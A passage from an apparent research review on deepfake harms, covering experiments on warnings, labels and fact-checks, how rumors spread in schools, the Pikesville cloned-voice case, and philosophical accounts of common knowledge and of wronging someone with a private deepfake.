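The main weakness of all three experiments is that John Carter and Amelia Palmer are fictional. Participants had to imagine an official and then imagine that someone had made a fake video of him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this "nested fiction" could have confused people about what counted as evidence. They point out that moviegoers judge characters guilty of crimes even though they know the film is fiction. But that comparison also suggests that some participants may have taken the confession as part of the plot and answered accordingly. This would fit the results of Experiment 1, where ratings were identical whether or not people accepted that the video was fake. However, nobody's written explanation mentioned confusion about the fiction, and in the later experiments people who accepted that the video was fake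 gave lower ratings than those who didn't.

The attention check may also have inflated the effect. To stay in the first two experiments, people who saw a confession had to say where Carter had hidden the money, a detail from the last few seconds of the video. People who read the warning and stopped listening would probably have failed and been excluded, even though the warning is supposed to make people ignore the video.

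Warnings could also be less effective now than when Clark and Lewandowsky collected their data, between 2022 and 2024. Of the people in Experiment 2 who read the specific warning and thought the video was fake, 71% pointed to something in the video itself, such as visual defects, and only 43% mentioned the warning. If a fake had no visible defects, viewers would have only the warning to go on.

A false warning that the real confession video was a deepfake lowered the guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29, so a guilty official could benefit from calling a genuine recording fake. The generic warning lowered the ratings for both videos without making people any more likely to think the video they watched was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against generic warnings, which seem to make people distrust video in general.

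### A false accusation by a fake witness

Spearing, Norgard, Clark, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments in which the deepfake accused someone else. In each, 1,250 participants in the United Kingdom read about a fictional hit-and-run that had put a woman in the hospital. Most then saw a deepfake of a podcast guest who claimed to have recognized the driver as Christian Whittaker, a local politician. Some first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, so its content was probably untrue. The control group only read about the crash.

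In Experiment 1, the warning reduced ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but they remained significantly higher than in the control group. The researchers also varied the fake witness's accent, expecting British participants to trust an Indian accent less. Instead, the Indian-accented version led to slightly higher guilt ratings, and participants were less likely to think it was a deepfake. Spearing and colleagues suspect that people notice the flaws in an artificial voice more easily when the accent is familiar.

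In Experiment 2, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of the video's effect. The warning alone removed less, leaving roughly two thirds of the effect when the witness was introduced as a respected doctor. That figure is a rough estimate calculated from the published test statistics, but it is based on about 250 people per group, compared with fewer than 50 per group for the 37% figure.

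It is unclear why the warning worked less well here than in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments. It was more cautious, describing the content only as "likely to be false," which may have weakened it. The crash was also unsolved. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants had no one else to suspect if Whittaker was not the driver, just as Johnson and Seifert's readers had no other cause for the fire. They contrast this with earlier studies of general impressions of a person, in which corrections often eliminated the influence of false information. Those studies typically used several vague descriptions of someone's behavior, so rejecting them left no event unexplained.

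If this is right, a correction should work better when it also explains what happened. Debunking a sexualized deepfake may leave less unexplained than debunking a false accusation, because "a classmate made it with an app" fully accounts for the picture. These experiments did not test that, and even a full explanation would not prevent a belief echo.

Outside the laboratory, discrediting the witness by telling viewers that she is a fraudster would also harm a second innocent person, because the woman in a deepfake never made the accusation. Spearing and colleagues raise this problem and do not recommend the tactic.

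### Labels on images

Warnings on social media are usually less prominent than a full screen of text before a video. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested small labels below images in two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online, with or without a label. They said how likely they were to share it, did an unrelated task and then rated how much they believed the post's claims.

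Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. This small change would move an average person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 41st. The wording mattered somewhat. A plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, and a label that also said the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34 in the second.

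The plain label had no significant effect on people's willingness to share the post in either experiment. People may share an image because it is funny or shocking, whether or not they believe it. A label could therefore reduce false belief among those who see it but do little to stop them from sharing the image with others, who may see it without the label.

All participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study saw an image, so there is no baseline for calculating a residual share. The researchers asked about belief only once, after a short delay, and note that their design cannot show how a label's effect changes over time. Some participants reported that they hadn't noticed the label.

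### Politicians' reputations

Experiments on reputation have produced conflicting results on whether a fact-check helps. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, used fake videos of two real politicians. Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the Capitol rioters in the American video, and Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech in the Dutch one. Petrova (2026) describes the results for the news site PsyPost in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

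More than 3,000 adults took part in 2021, answering questions at the start, two days later and three days after that. They found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, probably because opponents' ratings had little room to fall. A fact-check shown right after the video made people less likely to believe it, but did not repair the politician's reputation. Advice on spotting fake news, which some people read beforehand, had almost no effect.

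The damage had largely faded in both countries by the last survey, which is probably the best evidence against assuming that a deepfake permanently harms a reputation. But repetition may increase the damage. Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice thought worse of her than those who saw it once, although they found it no more believable.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about fact-checks in an experiment with 2,085 participants. Fake videos implicated an innocent politician in a scandal involving sex, corruption or prejudice. Both deepfakes and videos made with simpler editing damaged people's attitudes toward the politician, their emotions and their willingness to vote for him or her. Text-only fakes did not cause substantial damage. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

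Fact-checks repaired a reputation in one study but not in the other, most plausibly because the damage had different causes. Hameleers and colleagues' participants already doubted the videos, so a fact-check could not change much. Whatever lowered their opinion of Pelosi did not depend on believing that she had made the speech. But if Dan's participants mostly believed the scandals, a fact-check would have removed their reason for disapproval.

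Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, found some evidence that a fake can do damage without being believed. They showed each of 802 Austrians one of four videos of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission: a genuine video, a genuine video with a misleading caption, a crudely edited video, or a deepfake in which she said that Christian refugees from Ukraine were particularly welcome. Participants found the deepfake the least credible of the four, yet it was the only one that significantly lowered ratings of her integrity, from 4.06 with the genuine video to 3.54 on a seven-point scale.

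The crudely edited video, by contrast, made people more likely to believe that von der Leyen favored Christian refugees, but did not significantly change their view of her integrity. Belief and reputation can therefore change independently, at least over a few minutes. A grader in a misuse test who ranked the fakes by how convincing they were would have put the most damaging one last.

Some viewers may also have reacted to the message itself. In an unplanned analysis, participants who opposed immigration thought worse of von der Leyen after seeing the deepfake, which showed her welcoming refugees. If people dislike hearing a politician express views they oppose, even in a fake speech, part of the damage could be an affective echo that fades quickly, like the damage to Pelosi and Buma.

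The disagreement may also arise because, as Weikmann and colleagues note, people already knew Pelosi and Buma, while Dan's politician was fictitious. Participants know an invented politician only from the experiment, so a fact-check that declares the politician innocent may be the most important thing they learn. With Pelosi, the fact-check had to compete with years of strong feelings. But those feelings should also have made people's opinions of her harder to damage in the first place, so familiarity alone does not fully explain the disagreement.

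The content of the fact-checks may have mattered as well. According to Petrova, Hameleers and colleagues' fact-checks refuted the statements in the videos point by point. Showing that a statement is wrong does little to restore the reputation of someone who seems to have made it. This can't fully explain the result, because the fact-checks also made people doubt the footage. To separate these explanations, researchers could test the same fake and fact-check with both a familiar and an invented politician, and vary how plausible the fake is.

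### Targets, timing and deletion

The people depicted in these experiments were invented or famous, unlike most victims in schools. Hundreds of people knew the principal whose voice was imitated in the fake recording from Pikesville, Maryland, and would keep meeting him after they learned it was fake. Knowing the victim could make a fake easier to reject, because people have better evidence about someone they know, but each meeting could also remind them of the fake. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

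These studies also measure what viewers think, which is only one way a fake can cause harm. A lower integrity rating from an Austrian survey panel probably made no difference to von der Leyen's life. A much smaller change in opinion could matter more to a schoolgirl if it came from the pupils she eats lunch with.

In Clark and Lewandowsky's and Spearing and colleagues' experiments, the warning came before the video. In Hameleers and colleagues' study, the fact-checks came immediately after the fake. The pupils on the Louisiana school bus had no warning, and a correction often comes days after people have seen a fake. None of these studies shows what happens when someone has believed a fake for a week, discussed it with friends and only then learned the truth.

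Most of the researchers asked their questions within minutes, and even Hameleers and colleagues stopped after about five days. Their finding that the damage largely faded is encouraging, but their participants had little reason to think about the video between surveys. In a school or workplace, other people may bring it up, and longer studies are needed to test whether the damage would still fade there.

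None of these experiments measured the effect of deleting a file. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that regulators consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes, since warnings are not enough, but they did not compare viewers of a deleted video with viewers of one that stayed online. The later surveys in Hameleers and colleagues' study are the closest approximation, because participants answered from memory about a video no longer in front of them. In that limited sense, the results suggest that an attitude can recover within days without repeated exposure. Removal could help by preventing repeated exposure and keeping new viewers from seeing the fake, but it leaves earlier viewers' memories as they are.

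## Rumor: how a claim spreads without the file

In the experiments on fake confessions and fake speeches, everyone outside the control groups had seen the fake. In a school or a town, many people who form an opinion about a fake have only heard about it. They never see the label on the video, and deleting the video doesn't erase what they heard.

### Rumor, gossip, news and disinformation

The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied American rumors during the Second World War. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), they defined a rumor as a claim that people pass along without "secure standards of evidence." *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) keeps this criterion and adds that rumors arise in unclear or threatening situations and help people make sense of them. For example, an employee who hears from a colleague that the department will shrink may be right,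 but she has only weak evidence for it.

Rumor also differs from news in that reporters are supposed to confirm news with evidence. A convincing fake makes the two harder to tell apart, because it looks like evidence that would confirm a rumor.

Gossip is evaluative talk about people's private lives, and it can be based on solid evidence. People gossip to amuse each other, to bond and to exclude others. DiFonzo and Bordia cite a study of college campus gossip in which 68% was meant to shame its target and only 2% to praise. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive, so a claim can start as disinformation and become a rumor when someone who believes it repeats it.

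Talk about a sexualized deepfake usually mixes rumor and gossip. Some pupils ask each other whether the picture is real because they want to find out, while others gossip and laugh about it. DiFonzo and Bordia accept that such hybrids exist. Both kinds of talk can prolong the harm, so unverified gossip also counts as rumor here.

### Why people pass a claim on

Allport and Postman summarized their view in a formula:

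R ∼ i × a

R is the amount of rumor, i is how important the subject is to the people involved, and a is how ambiguous the evidence is. Because the formula multiplies i and a, a rumor needs both importance and ambiguity. People don't spread rumors about subjects that don't matter to them or about claims that everyone can check. The formula is more a rule of thumb than a law, since neither importance nor ambiguity has a natural unit.

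Later researchers added anxiety and plausibility to the explanation of why rumors spread. An overview by EBSCO, a research database company, notes that people more often spread rumors they find credible, and that rumors may help them cope with uncertainty and anxiety. DiFonzo and Bordia argue that a threat to someone's pride can have the same effect as a threat to their safety. They asked people to imagine various situations at work. In preliminary results, those who imagined that their supervisor had broken an unwritten agreement were much more likely to spread a negative rumor about that supervisor.

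People don't have to be gullible to spread a rumor. *How Idle Is Idle Talk* (2007), a review of a century of rumor research, argues that people often build up the ambiguity around a rumor themselves and know that their relationship to the information is subjective. A pupil can sincerely say "I don't know if it's true, but..." and still pass the claim on to the listener.

### What changes in the retelling

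Allport and Postman also studied retelling in the laboratory. One person described a picture to someone who had not seen it, who described it to a third person, and so on. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, a loss they called leveling. The details that survived became more prominent, which they called sharpening. People also changed details to fit their expectations, a process they called assimilation. One picture showed an ambulance carrying boxes marked TNT, but participants often said it was carrying medical supplies.

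Leveling could turn "someone used an app to make a fake nude of her" into "there's a nude of her." If the app is the most interesting part of the story, though, sharpening would preserve it. Listeners in the laboratory chains also could not ask questions or compare versions, as students in a school corridor can. Someone who only hears the image described will not learn that it had a watermark or label unless the speaker mentions it.

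A speaker can also damage someone's reputation without claiming anything. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues had students read headlines about people they didn't know and then give their impressions of those people. Some headlines accused the person of something, such as links to the Mafia. Others asked whether the accusation was true, denied it, or reported something harmless. Questions lowered opinions of the person nearly as much as accusations did, and even denials did some damage. In another experiment, a less credible source made accusations considerably less damaging but had less effect on questions.

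Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, propose that people treat a question as evidence because they know that others usually have some reason for asking. A listener who is asked "Have you seen the picture of her?" infers that there is a picture, and may also infer that it is worth seeing.

A principal who wants to tell the whole school that a picture is fake faces a dilemma, because a denial can itself raise suspicion. *Rape Rumors* describes two studies in which people read about sexual assaults at a college they did not know. Reports of a rumor and reports denying it both raised readers' concern about the college, though less than reports that stated the assaults as fact. The studies concerned a college's safety, and a person's reputation may work differently. But a denial can help only with people who have already heard the claim, and some pupils will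 first hear it from the principal's announcement.

### An invented school with 400 pupils

Suppose 20 of a school's 400 pupils see a fake image of a classmate before an app deletes every copy. In each round of conversations, every pupil who has just learned of the image tells two others who do not know about it, and tells no one after that.

| Round | Pupils who tell | Pupils who learn of it | Total who know | Of these, never saw it |
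|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 140 | 120 |
| 3 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 280 |

After three rounds 300 pupils know, and 280 of them never saw the image. If each person tells r others, the total after n rounds is

20 × (1 + r + r² + ... + rⁿ)

The result depends heavily on r. If each pupil tells only one other, 80 know after three rounds. If only half the pupils tell anyone, and each of those tells one other, about 38 know after three rounds and the total never passes 40. A boring image, or a class that disapproves of gossip, could therefore stop a rumor almost immediately.

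The example also assumes that pupils always find listeners who haven't heard the rumor. If they pick two schoolmates at random, some will already know, and on average about 185 pupils know after three rounds. The rumor then slows and stops at about 325 pupils. Real pupils mostly talk to their friends, who share friends with each other, so even more of their listeners would probably already know. If pupils never talk to anyone outside their own year group, the rumor can't leave it.

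In the 1960s, the mathematicians Daryl Daley and David Kendall studied a model in which people stop telling a rumor once they meet someone who already knows it. In the model, about a fifth of a large population never hears the rumor.

Fast removal helps in the short run. If only five pupils had seen the image instead of 20, 75 would know after three rounds instead of 300. With listeners chosen at random, however, the rumor would eventually reach about 320 pupils, almost as many as if 20 had seen the image. The delay is useful mainly if something else curbs the rumor in the meantime, such as the school dealing with the matter or pupils losing interest.

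The least realistic assumption may be that every copy is gone. If one pupil kept a screenshot, some of the 280 would see the image after all. The example also counts only who knows about the image, not how many of the 300 believe it is real, think less of the girl or care.

### The Pikesville recording

On January 17, 2024, people began sharing an audio clip that sounded like Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore. The speaker complained about "ungrateful black kids" and about Jewish people. Pikesville has large Black and Jewish populations. According to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*, one version had nearly two million views within hours, about 60 times the suburb's population.

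The clip was fake. Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) report the prosecutors' later account in *‘Life will never be the same’*. Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert to a voice-cloning website. Someone then edited the result and added background noise to make it more realistic. Police tied Darien to the email account used to send the clip to two teachers, with the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording." The clip was on social media about half an hour later. Eiswert had been talking to Darien about not renewing Darien's contract and, police said, was also looking into payments Darien had made with school money.

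Eiswert told detectives on the first day that the clip was fake and that he suspected Darien. The public took much longer to get a clear answer. When a local reporter wrote that the administrators' union believed the clip was AI-generated, many readers took this for an excuse and became angrier. About two months after the clip appeared, two outside experts told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that it was almost certainly AI-generated. One of them, Siwei Lyu, had run it through five detection programs. Four put the probability at 99% and the fifth at 74%. Pupils still told reporters they believed the words were Eiswert's. The school district had not announced any finding, and the head of the union complained that the lack of information was adding to the damage.

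Importance and ambiguity were therefore both high for 99 days. *Disgruntled high school athletic director uses AI to clone principal's voice* (Finley, 2024) reports that during this time Eiswert went on leave and received threats, and police guarded his house. On April 25, the police chief announced "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic," and police charged Darien. Education Week (2024) describes a school community divided over whether the clip was real.

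The clip was also plausible because it contained school jargon and staff names and matched what some listeners had experienced. Alfie Malone, a Black man from Baltimore, told the BBC that it reminded him of slurs he had heard at school and at work. Before sharing it, he compared it with genuine recordings of Eiswert, and they sounded the same. Because the voice was cloned, a check that might have raised doubts about an ordinary rumor gave him a reason to believe the clip.

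The recording seemed to have come from a hidden microphone, so staff worried that there were more recording devices in the building, a fear that went beyond anything in the clip. Labeling the clip as fake would not have fully removed that fear, because the person who made it worked at the school and really had recorded the principal.

In August 2024, four months after the police announcement, a woman named Sharon who lived opposite the school spoke to the BBC's reporter for several minutes as though the clip were real. When her husband reminded her that it was fake, she agreed that she had learned this later, but she was still angry. Malone had a friend who did not know it was fake, and he thought many people in the city did not know either.

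These two reactions call for different remedies. Malone's friend had never received the correction, so better publicity might have helped. Sharon had received it, and her reaction resembles the laboratory results on corrected misinformation. But she may have been angry at whoever made the clip, which would be reasonable and not unfair to Eiswert. The BBC's evidence is a handful of conversations, so it can't show how common either reaction was. The case is good evidence that a claim can outlast an official correction. It is weaker evidence that a claim can outlast the file, because the BBC's evidence doesn't establish that the clip was offline by August.

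The court cases took much longer. In April 2025, Darien entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations, meaning that he accepted that prosecutors could prove the charge but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. He also predicted that a "good section of the community" would always see Eiswert differently, "whether it's deserved or not." (In November 2026, a federal judge sentenced Darien to 20 years in a separate case of child sexual exploitation, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).)

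Eiswert sued the school district in January 2025. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, he alleged that the district removed him even though his union had passed on forensic experts' doubts about the recording, and that the district then failed to correct the record. The parties settled that autumn, but the Banner could not learn the terms.

Eiswert now runs a middle school in the same county. At the plea hearing he told the court he was "slowly rebuilding" his career and beginning to heal, but that the experience would never leave him. His return to a principal's job suggests his reputation at least partly recovered, or that his employer's opinion of him recovered faster than the neighbors' did.

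### Tarran Frost

Even an unconvincing fake can start years of talk. Tarran Frost, a school captain in the Australian state of Victoria, was 16 when a schoolmate told her that a nude picture of her had gone around a school bus by AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files between nearby devices. Ciccarelli (2026) tells her story in *Tarran's classmates were AirDropping a photo on the school bus*, written for the Australian women's site Mamamia.

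Frost didn't find a copy of the picture until lunch. Somebody had taken a bikini selfie from her Instagram account, removed the bikini with a tool meant for blemishes and written her name, misspelled, across the picture. At first she was relieved, because she thought it was too badly done for anyone to believe. Then a boy who had sent her a screenshot said it was unfortunate when your nudes leak. She asked him whether he couldn't tell it was fake. He may have believed it or been teasing her.

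She then faced sexual rumors, prank calls and invitations to random group chats until she finished Year 12. She told Ciccarelli that people assume the picture was the worst of it, but "that was really the start of it." She spent lunchtimes planning how to reach her classroom before the others. By the end of Year 11 she had a persistent rash that turned out to be stress eczema, and she saw a psychologist throughout her final year. The school never found out who made the picture, partly because AirDrop left no trail.

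The rumors seem to have shifted from the picture to new claims about Frost. Most of her classmates could see that the picture was fake, and a correction limited to that fact would not have addressed the new claims. She had to deny those one by one, and she described feeling that she had to explain herself all the time.

This is one person's account, given several years later, and it does not establish how long copies of the picture survived. Frost was angry for a long time after leaving school, but at 19 she described herself as "fantastic." She has supportive friends and is studying to be a teacher.

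### How much does the fake add?

Rumors don't need AI, and many would have started without it. DiFonzo and Bordia mention a man who was angry at his boss and spread a false rumor that the boss had herpes. The rumor lasted at least two years, apparently without even a doctored photo. Frost's tormentors needed only a blemish tool for their picture, and the prank calls seem to have begun before it appeared. If pupils were already harassing her, the picture may have been as much a symptom of the bullying as a cause.

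This objection is right that it would be a mistake to blame a generated artifact for everything people say after it appears. The relevant comparison is with the same accusation made without the artifact:

added effect = harm with the claim and the fake − harm with the claim alone

In Eiswert's case, the recording probably added a lot. Without it, Darien would have been an employee in a dispute with his boss, reporting something only he had heard. Some people might have believed him, but it is hard to imagine his claim getting two million views. In Frost's case, the picture added little credibility. It may have mattered more because it gave a whole bus something to look at together, and a better fake from an AI app might not have changed the following two years much.

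To measure how much a generated fake adds to the effect of an accusation, researchers could randomly assign people to hear the accusation alone, to hear it and see the fake, or to receive neither. They would then have to follow what participants told others, and check weeks later what everyone in the chain believed. Comparing real schools with and without such pictures would be less reliable, because pupils who make them may already be more hostile to the victim.

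The contrast between fake videos and text-only fakes in Dan's study suggests that a video can add a lot to a claim. AI may not be the reason, since conventionally edited videos did damage too. But Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that deepfake videos of fake scandals about the US senator Elizabeth Warren were no better at deceiving people than the same stories told in text or audio.

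Both experiments tested what viewers thought of a politician. A written story from a researcher is a poor substitute for a rumor from a friend, because the listener can ask a friend questions and may trust the friend more than any video. Neither experiment tested whether people who had seen a fake would talk about it longer than people who had only heard the claim, and the answer matters most for someone in Frost's position.

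## Social knowledge: what people know that others know

Most of Tarran Frost's classmates could see that the picture was fake, so false belief explains little of what happened to her. But the pupils on the bus could tell that others had seen it or heard about it. Knowing what others know can change how a group treats someone, even if everyone in the group has the facts right.

### Private, shared and common knowledge

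Suppose thirty pupils each get a fake nude of a classmate in a separate message. Their knowledge is private if each knows about the picture but not whether anyone else does. It becomes shared knowledge when they also learn, up to some point, what the others know, for example by comparing phones. It is common knowledge when everyone knows about the picture, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without limit.

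The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a formal definition. In simplified notation, let K₁(A) mean that everyone in the group knows A. Then:

K₂(A) = everyone knows K₁(A)

K₃(A) = everyone knows K₂(A)

common knowledge of A = K₁(A) and K₂(A) and K₃(A) and so on

With thirty separate messages, K₁ is true and K₂ is false. (The labels vary. The encyclopedia calls K₁ "mutual knowledge", and some authors would already call it shared.)

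The philosopher David Lewis, who published the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, argued that people can have it without thinking infinitely many thoughts. Something only needs to happen in the open, so that everyone who notices it can tell that the others have noticed it too and will draw the same conclusions. People then have reason to believe each further step, even if they never think it through. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what a group believes in this way may be false. For example, everyone at a school can believe that a picture exists, and believe that the others believe it too, when there is no such picture.

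How a picture is shared matters as well as what it shows, because it can affect whether viewers know who else has seen it. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) compares emailing a group by "cc", which lets recipients see who else got the message, with "bcc", which hides the other names. A group chat works like cc, and thirty separate Snapchat messages work like bcc. A boy who holds up his phone on a bus creates common knowledge among everyone who can see both the screen and one another.

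Chwe also argues that news spreads slowly in groups where people's friends know each other, but that these groups are good at creating common knowledge because members are more likely to know what their friends know. So although overlapping friendships slow a rumor, they may make things worse for the person it is about, at least among the pupils she sees every day.

### The butcher and the baker

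Steven Pinker's research group at Harvard tested whether common knowledge changes what people do, beyond the effect of shared knowledge. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) reports four experiments, which had 1,033 participants in total according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

Participants played an online game in pairs, one as a butcher and the other as a baker. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit, or try to work together, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together could pay more, but a player who tried it was relying on the partner to do the same. The researchers varied what a player knew about this opportunity:

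- The player knew about it but had no idea what the partner knew.
- The player also knew that the partner knew.
- The player also knew that the partner knew that the player knew.
- A loudspeaker announced it to both.

About 15% of players tried to work together when they had private knowledge, about 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when they had common knowledge, according to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives about 10%, just under half and about 90%. Players with shared knowledge both already knew that working together would pay more. The loudspeaker message that created common knowledge added no new information about the market, but it raised the rate by about 35 percentage points.

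The difference is larger for pairs than for individuals. If each member of a pair independently tries to work together 50% of the time, the pair succeeds 25% of the time. At 85%, the pair succeeds 72% of the time. An activity that needs ten people would depend even more on common knowledge.

The line between shared and common knowledge is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments with 802 participants, using a game in which full common knowledge was impossible. Players often behaved as if they had it after only a few levels of shared knowledge, even though the mistake cost them money. Pupils probably don't need infinitely many levels either. They may treat a picture as common knowledge once they know that most of the class has seen it and that most of the class realizes this.

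These were games between strangers in which cooperation helped both players and harmed no one. The results show that people respond to what others know, but not that common knowledge makes pupils cruel.

### When everyone knows it is fake

Chwe calls a situation a coordination problem when each person wants to take part only if others do. Ganging up on someone can be one. Suppose a class has seen a fake nude of a girl named Maya, and everyone agrees that it is fake. A boy can still invent a nickname that alludes to the picture. It gets a laugh only if the listeners understand it, and he knows they will. A girl who would like to eat lunch with Maya may still stay away because she expects comments from the others.

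Common knowledge can also protect Maya. If several pupils say openly that making the picture was disgusting, others who privately agree will learn that they are not alone. The outcome depends on how the group uses this knowledge, and some classes will turn on the boy who made the picture.

A school assembly about the picture could have opposite effects on the class, even if every pupil already knows what the principal is going to say. A logic puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why announcing a known fact can matter. Two guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy, which both already know, and rings a bell to give messy guests a chance to wipe their faces. Neither moves, because each thinks the cook may mean the other. When the bell rings again, each realizes that the other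 must have stayed still because they also saw a messy face, and both reach for a napkin. Neither could have worked this out without the announcement. An assembly would likewise make it common knowledge that the picture is fake, but also that everyone knows about the picture.

People sometimes avoid creating common knowledge out of kindness. Chwe describes a hotel butler who walks in on a naked woman and says loudly, "Pardon me, sir," which lets her think he did not see her properly. A classmate who has seen the picture can do something similar for Maya by never revealing that he has. Maya may suspect that he has seen it, but she doesn't have to face him knowing that they both know.

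Maya may feel ashamed although she did nothing wrong. Delton, Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues (2018) tested the theory that people feel shame when others might think badly of them, whether or not they blame themselves. Participants imagined doing something blameless that others could take the wrong way. They expected to feel more ashamed the more public the act was, which supported the theory. Imagining such an act is milder than being the target of a sexualized deepfake, but the result helps explain why telling a victim that she has no reason to be ashamed may not be enough.

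A simpler explanation for how classmates behave may be that each of them privately thinks a little less of Maya after seeing the picture, as in a belief echo, and would treat her the same way if nobody else had seen it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show people the same fake, telling some that only they have seen it and others that the whole group has. None of the deepfake experiments on belief and reputation did this, so it remains plausible but unproven that social knowledge adds to the harm beyond the effect of private attitudes.

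### Four cases

The carriers are easier to tell apart in four invented cases than in real events. In each case, no copy of a picture exists by the end.

| Case | Beliefs | Rumor | Social knowledge | Lasting harm to Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone saw the picture and knows it is fake | No false belief | Possible | Yes | Likely |
| Nobody saw a picture, but everyone thinks one exists | False belief that it exists | Yes | Yes, but based on a falsehood | Likely |
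| A boy made it, told nobody and deleted it | None, except perhaps his own attitude to Maya | No | No | Little or none |
| A boy made it and deleted it, but told Maya he had sent it to everyone | Maya's false belief | No | Only Maya's mistaken idea of what others know | Yes, while she believes him |

If the pupils all saw the picture together, for example on a classroom screen, each would know that the others had seen it, and neither deleting the picture nor fact-checking it would change that. The harm would fade only if they lost interest, made new friends or decided to treat Maya well.

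In the case where nobody saw a picture, a boy has only boasted about making one. No AI model produced anything, so this is not strictly a harm of generated content. But pupils may find the boast easier to believe because they know that such apps exist. The boast is also hard to disprove. At Sixth Ward Middle School, the adults found no pictures and wrongly concluded that none existed. Some pupils may doubt the boast but assume that everyone else believes it, and treat Maya accordingly.

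If the boy made the picture and told nobody, Maya doesn't learn of it, though he may look at her differently afterwards and she may notice. If he confesses years later, the harm could begin then, long after the file is gone. Whether she suffers any harm before that depends on what counts as an adverse effect on a life. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that being betrayed by your friends is a misfortune even if you never find out. On that view, the secret picture could harm Maya too, but it does not if the only effects that count are those she could feel or those that change how others treat her.

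If the boy falsely tells Maya that he sent the picture, her classmates know nothing, but she may still stop eating lunch with them or stay home. Learning that he lied could remove the entire cause of her distress, but it is hard to prove that nobody has seen a file. If she asks her classmates whether they have seen it, she may start the rumor.

### Wronging and harming

Harming someone means making her life go worse, while wronging someone means violating a claim she has on others, such as a claim to privacy. The two often occur together, but either can happen without the other. A boy who reads his sister's diary and puts it back unnoticed wrongs her, perhaps without harming her. A runner who wins a race fairly may make a rival's life worse without wronging him. Philosophers who write about deepfakes disagree mostly about those that are kept secret, because they cannot explain what is wrong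 with such a picture by pointing to its effects on the victim.

In *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020), Carl Öhman presents a puzzle about such a case. He also discussed it in an interview with Malbas (2019). Most people think it is wrong to make a sexualized deepfake of someone without consent, but acceptable to have a sexual fantasy about someone without consent. If the maker never shows the deepfake to anyone, it is hard to say what the difference is, because in both cases he uses what he has seen of a person to create a sexual image for himself. Someone who holds both opinions must give one up or find a relevant difference.

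Öhman thinks that a private deepfake, considered in isolation, is no worse than a fantasy. He thinks the difference is social, because sexualized deepfakes are a practice that overwhelmingly targets women and helps to degrade them as a group, and private fantasies do not play that role. This explains why people generally disapprove of such deepfakes, but it does not give Maya much of a personal complaint. She presumably objects that the boy did this to her, and she would object even if deepfakes of women were rare. The argument is also weaker for a deepfake of a boy.

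De Ruiter (2021) argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. It matters whether the person depicted would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers and what the maker intended. She argues that deepfakes are distinctively wrong when they use someone's digital likeness to portray her in a way she would not accept. Because face and voice are so closely tied to identity, de Ruiter thinks people should have a moral right to protection against such manipulation. On this account, the boy seems to wrong Maya as soon as he makes the secret picture. He does not wrong her by fantasizing, because a fantasy involves no digital likeness. If he only boasts about a picture, he wrongs her by lying about her, but not in the way distinctive of deepfakes.

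Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, focus more on how a deepfake affects someone's dealings with other people. They describe "illocutionary wronging", in which a published fake forces a person to deny or explain it when she would rather not speak. This fits Frost, who felt she constantly had to explain herself. It also fits the case of the boast, although Rini and Cohen write about actual recordings. It does not apply to the secret picture, because Maya has nothing to answer. But they also object to the way some sexualized deepfakes combine parts of different women into a pliable character who cannot consent, and that objection does not obviously require an audience. Their most speculative concern is that many altered recordings of one person's life could make her doubt her own memory.

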